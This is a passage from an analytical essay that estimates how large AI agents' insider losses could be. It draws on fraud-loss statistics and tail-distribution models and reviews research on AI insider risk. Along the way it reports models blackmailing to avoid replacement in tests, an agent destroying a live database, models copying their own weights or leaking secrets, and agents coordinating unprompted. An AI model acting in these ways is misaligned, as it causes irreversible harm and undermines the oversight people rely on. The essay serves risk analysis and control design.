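The survey supports the earlier suggestion that reach rarely limits a typical human fraud. The median loss was between $100,000 and $126,000 in every size group, and it was highest at organisations with fewer than 100 employees. A company with 10,000 employees has far more to steal than one with 50, yet the typical fraudster took about the same from either. Weaker controls at small companies may hide some effect of size.

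### A curve through the survey's losses

One way to estimate losses above the cap is to fit a curve to the published figures and extend it. A common choice for quantities that vary by large multiples is a lognormal curve, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve. With a median loss of $104,000 and a standard deviation of 2.5 in the natural logarithms, each step of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the loss by about 12.

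| | ACFE survey | Lognormal curve |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of cases cost no more than | $22,000 | $19,000 |
| A quarter of cases cost at least | $600,000 | $560,000 |
| Cases of $1 million or more | 20% | 18% |
| Mean with the top 2.5% capped | $1,457,000 | $1,050,000 |

The curve fits the middle of the survey well. Extended upwards, it puts the one-in-1,000 case near $235 million and the one-in-10,000 case near $1.1 billion. The second figure extrapolates far beyond the survey's 2,402 cases and is sensitive to the spread. The lower quartile alone suggests a spread of 2.3, which puts the one-in-10,000 case at $540 million, while the upper quartile alone suggests 2.6, which puts it at $1.65 billion.

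Known insider losses give a rough test of this curve. On it, a loss the size of Dixon's should occur about once in 160 cases, and one the size of Société Générale's about once in 170,000. Cirillo and Taleb also mention the $1.4 billion that the Japanese bank Daiwa lost to fraudulent trading, a size of loss that should occur about once in 14,000 cases. The ACFE has analysed nearly 25,000 cases since 1996. In a sample of that size, the curve implies about two losses as large as Daiwa's and a one-in-seven chance of one as large as Société Générale's.

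Neither bank's loss contradicts the curve, because nobody knows how many frauds the world has had. If there have been a million, the curve predicts about six with losses above $6 billion. The comparison is also loose because a trader's bets can lose far more than the trader could ever pocket, so these losses are more like Knight's than Crundwell's.

The last row of the table is a better reason for doubt. The survey's capped mean is 39% higher than the curve's, so even below the cap, large losses must be bigger or more frequent than the curve predicts.

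### Studies of extreme losses

Researchers who study extreme losses often use a power law instead. Above some threshold, the chance that a loss exceeds x is proportional to 1 ÷ x^α, where α is the tail index. A loss ten times as large is ten times as rare if α is 1, but only 4.5 times as rare if α is 0.65. On the lognormal curve, a loss ten times the one-in-1,000 loss is 33 times as rare.

When the index is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean. Any sample has an average, but that average never settles as more losses are added, because eventually a new loss is large enough to pull it up.

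*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) lists many kinds of loss that seem to have an infinite mean. The tail index is about 0.65 for the sizes of detected corporate frauds and between 0.6 and 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents.

*The Modelling of Operational Risk* (Moscadelli, 2004) analysed more than 47,000 losses from 89 banks. Operational losses come from failed internal processes, people or systems, or from outside events, so they include losses caused by a dishonest official or a faulty trading program. This category matches the range of things that can go wrong with an agent better than fraud alone does.

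Moscadelli's tail indices for eight lines of business ranged from 0.7 to 1.2, and six were below 1. Later authors disagree about how many of the six are clearly below 1 at the 95% confidence level. Chen and Wang count two, as does *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024), while Cirillo and Taleb count three: corporate finance, trading and sales, and payment and settlement. For the other lines, a finite mean is still possible.

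The extrapolation depends heavily on the choice of curve. The power laws below start at $1 million, a loss that 20% of the ACFE's cases reached.

| Curve | One-in-1,000 case | One-in-10,000 case |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | $235 million | $1.1 billion |
| Power law, α = 1 | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Power law, α = 0.65 | $3.5 billion | $120 billion |

With an index of 0.65, the capped mean is about $1.5 million, much closer to the ACFE's figure than the lognormal curve's $1.05 million. This doesn't prove that thefts have such a heavy tail, because the survey also includes 101 financial statement frauds, whose amounts are misstatements rather than thefts. Those frauds had a mean of $13.9 million and may account for around two-fifths of the survey's total losses. The fraud index that Chen and Wang cite also comes from misstatement data.

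### The employer's value as a limit

Few employers have $120 billion to lose, and Cirillo and Taleb's method starts from this kind of limit. A loss can't exceed the bank's whole value, even if the data look as though they come from a distribution with no upper limit. *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) had already described the difficulties that infinite means create for banks, including what Cirillo and Taleb call the "one loss causes ruin" problem.

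Their solution is to choose an upper limit H, such as the bank's market value, and a lower limit L, the smallest loss under study. They then stretch each loss y onto a new scale:

z = L − H × ln((H − y) ÷ (H − L))

When a loss y is small compared with the upper limit H, the stretched loss z is almost equal to y. As y approaches H, z goes to infinity. Because the stretched losses have no upper limit, the method can legitimately fit a heavy-tailed curve without one to them. It then converts the results back to actual losses, whose mean is always finite.

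In corporate finance, the limit mainly affected the largest losses. Halving it from 100 billion to 50 billion hardly moved the 99th-percentile loss but lowered the average of the losses beyond that point by 13%.

In the loss formula used here, A does the same job as H, but it is usually smaller, since few people or agents can reach everything an employer owns. The effect of A is easiest to see with a simple cut-off. Suppose that losses start at $10,000 with a tail index of 0.65, and that each loss stops at the actor's reach (the figures are invented):

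| Reach | Median loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $29,000 | $125,000 |
| $100 million | $29,000 | $700,000 |
| $10 billion | $29,000 | $3.6 million |

An employer who looked only at the median would see no reason to care whether an agent could reach $1 million or $10 billion.

### More actors, larger maximum

The largest loss also depends on how many actors could cause one. If each of N independent frauds has a probability p of exceeding some amount, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Under the lognormal curve, a single fraud has a 0.1% chance of exceeding $235 million. With 1,000 such frauds, the chance that at least one exceeds that amount is 63%.

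The loss we should expect to see once grows with the number of frauds. Going from 10,000 frauds to 100,000 raises it from $1.1 billion to $4.4 billion on the lognormal curve. With a tail index of 0.65, it would rise 35-fold, unless limited by how much money a perpetrator could reach. So even if each agent were no more likely than a person to cause a large loss, we should expect a larger maximum loss if there were ten times as many agents as people.

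Copies of a model don't fail independently, which makes very large combined losses more likely. Suppose 1,000 companies each give an agent access to $1 million, and each agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of emptying the account in any year. The expected loss across all the companies is $1 million a year. If the failures are independent, the total reaches $5 million in only about one year in 270. If every copy fails at once for the same reason, the companies lose nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year out of 1,000. The risk to a single company is the same in both cases, but an insurer that covers all of them is far more likely to face a very large loss if the copies fail together.

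Heavy tails in human fraud losses may have a cause that agents lack. *Fraud Power Laws* (Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou, 2022) proposes that managers start small, learn from each undetected fraud that the monitoring is weak, and then steal rapidly growing amounts. Dixon's losses, which grew 32-fold in 17 years, fit this pattern well. In the paper's model, looking harder for fraud can even increase it, because the manager learns sooner that the monitor is ineffective.

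An agent that starts each task without memory of the last can't learn in this way, although OpenAI's agents managed something similar by sharing their discoveries on a message board. But agents' losses could have a heavy tail even without learning. Chen and Wang note that company sizes follow a power law with an index near 1. If failing agents emptied whatever they could reach, and their reach grew in proportion to company size, their losses would have about the same tail as company sizes.

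### What pushes the figures too low or too high

Each way in which an agent differs from a human fraudster affects one or more terms of the loss formula.

| Difference | Term affected | Effect on the largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | v | Raises it, until the loss reaches A |
| Many copies | n, and total A if they work at different companies | Raises it |
| Wide access from the first day | A | Raises it |
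| Harm not measured in money | A | Raises it by an amount nobody can state |
| Narrow permissions | A | Lowers it |
| Complete logs | T | Lower it if someone reads them in time |
| Reversible actions | A, counting only what can be lost for good | Lower it |
| Quick revocation | T, for every copy at once | Lowers it if something is left to save |
| No private enrichment | Typical v | Leaves the ceiling unchanged |

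Agents are fast and easy to copy whatever the employer does, but the things that reduce the largest possible loss mostly depend on the employer's work. In several of the cases, the employer hadn't done that work. The unread Claude logs are the clearest example.

The terms also interact. A very fast agent can take everything within its reach before anyone stops it, so its employer gains more from reducing A than from reducing T. Reducing T usually helps more against a slow human thief.

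It is less clear which way the lack of a motive for private enrichment skews the estimate. Without that motive, most agents will probably never cause a loss close to the largest they could. But a thief may buy things that can be sold to repay the victim, as Crundwell's horses and houses were, whereas a deletion leaves no one holding assets to recover. Even in human fraud, though, 56% of the organisations in the ACFE's survey recovered nothing, and only 15% recovered everything.

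The whole calculation can mislead when the harm has no price. A database can be valued at what it would cost to rebuild, but there is no reasonable proxy for the value of a leaked weapon design, and entering an arbitrary figure for A would make the answer look more precise than it is.

Fraud statistics can understate or overstate an agent's largest possible loss, depending on the agent's permissions. Suppose a company has $20 million in its main account and uses an agent to pay its suppliers (the figures in this example are invented). If the agent can send any amount to anyone and the payments are final, the largest possible loss is $20 million, 400 times the survey's $50,000 median for frauds by ordinary employees. Suppose instead that the bank rejects anything above $20,000 a day in total, and a person compares the payments with the suppliers' own invoices every morning before the agent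 can send more. If the person catches every false payment, the largest possible loss through that account is $20,000. The survey's employee median is more than twice that amount, and a quarter of employee frauds cost at least 15 times as much.

The survey's typical losses are therefore far below the largest possible loss for an agent that has wide access and can take irreversible actions, and they can be above it for an agent with tight limits. The extrapolated $1.1 billion is too high for almost any single agent, since few have access to a billion dollars, but too low for one that can sign withdrawals at the largest cryptocurrency exchange.

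### The case for treating the two risks as the same

Pistillo and colleagues write about national security, where the worst losses are rarely financial. Starting from consequences, they argue that human and AI insider risks are functionally indistinguishable. They match behaviour that researchers have observed in models to categories in US insider-risk guidance. A model that secretly passed classified information to outsiders would have committed a leak, and one that copied its own weights elsewhere might have stolen government property. A model that disclosed a secret by mistake would have caused what the guidance calls a spill. Their human examples include Terry Childs, a network engineer who denied the city of San Francisco control over parts of its network.

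They then argue that models may pose a greater risk than people, because the government has working programmes for people and no equivalent for models. This is consistent with calling the two risks indistinguishable if that comparison is of the risks before any safeguards. They recommend testing each model under the conditions of its intended use, monitoring it continuously, blocking harmful actions, and adding controls that hold even if the model gets past the tests and monitoring.

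The agent in the PocketOS case closely fits their definition of an insider. It had legitimate access to the company's systems and did serious harm without malice, so a policy that covered only ill-intentioned people would have missed it. This evidence strongly supports extending insider programmes to models. However, the market access rule that the SEC enforced against Knight did cover orders sent by software, so not all rules have this gap.

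The claim does not help predict the size or speed of a loss. One human measure that Pistillo and colleagues want to adapt is engaging people who seem to be "on the path to a hostile, negligent, or damaging act". Crundwell was on such a path for two decades, but the PocketOS agent gave no warning, so this measure could not have been used. Human insider programmes also don't have to plan for 700 employees joining the same attack within weeks. Of the three recommendations, controls that hold when everything else fails suit these cases best, and they don't depend on models resembling people.

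### The case for adapting personnel security

Martin and Mercer also think the two kinds of insider have much in common, but they argue this by comparing them feature by feature. They say both vary in how deliberate and covert their harmful acts are, how much outsiders influence them, when they turn harmful, what access they have, and how competent they are. The differences they list include an AI system's speed, its weaker ability to act on physical objects, the lack of anyone clearly accountable for it, and how much less research there is on its behaviour.

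One proposal sorts protective measures into those an organisation takes before it trusts someone, those it takes afterwards, and foundations such as governance. The first group changes most for AI agents. Checks on identity, criminal records and debts have no direct equivalent for a model, so the proposed substitutes are evaluations, the model's reputation and scrutiny of its training data. Most of the later measures, including access controls, monitoring and reporting channels, carry over with little change, though dismissal becomes decommissioning. The proposal also suggests having models from different vendors check one another's work, which is sensible because copies of the same model often share mistakes.

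This approach handles the cases better because each difference on the list can change the estimate. They anticipated the simulated office experiments when they observed that organisations can test a model in a day but need much longer to assess a person.

Later events have cast doubt on some of Martin and Mercer's judgements from early 2025. They thought an AI system unlikely to become hostile just because it was about to be decommissioned, but later that year several models resorted to blackmail in contrived tests where the threat of replacement was the only pressure. They also wrote that AI systems generally don't interact with one another and work in teams only when people assign them to, but OpenAI's agents found one another without any such assignment.

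In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Martin and Mercer predicted that AI insiders would be harder to find than human ones. The cases so far give this little support. Crundwell's secret account stayed hidden for nearly 21 years, while the longest delay in detection among the AI cases was about seven months, and the evidence was in the logs throughout. The comparison cannot settle the question, because agents have not been in wide use for 21 years and a well-hidden case would not appear in the table.

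Martin and Mercer define security risk as the amount of harm likely to arise if nobody takes further action. That is close to an expected loss, which is the right measure for deciding how much to spend on protection overall but a poor guide to the largest possible loss. By that measure, the PocketOS agent might have looked like a small risk on the morning of 24 April, even though it could already read a file containing the token that could delete the live database.
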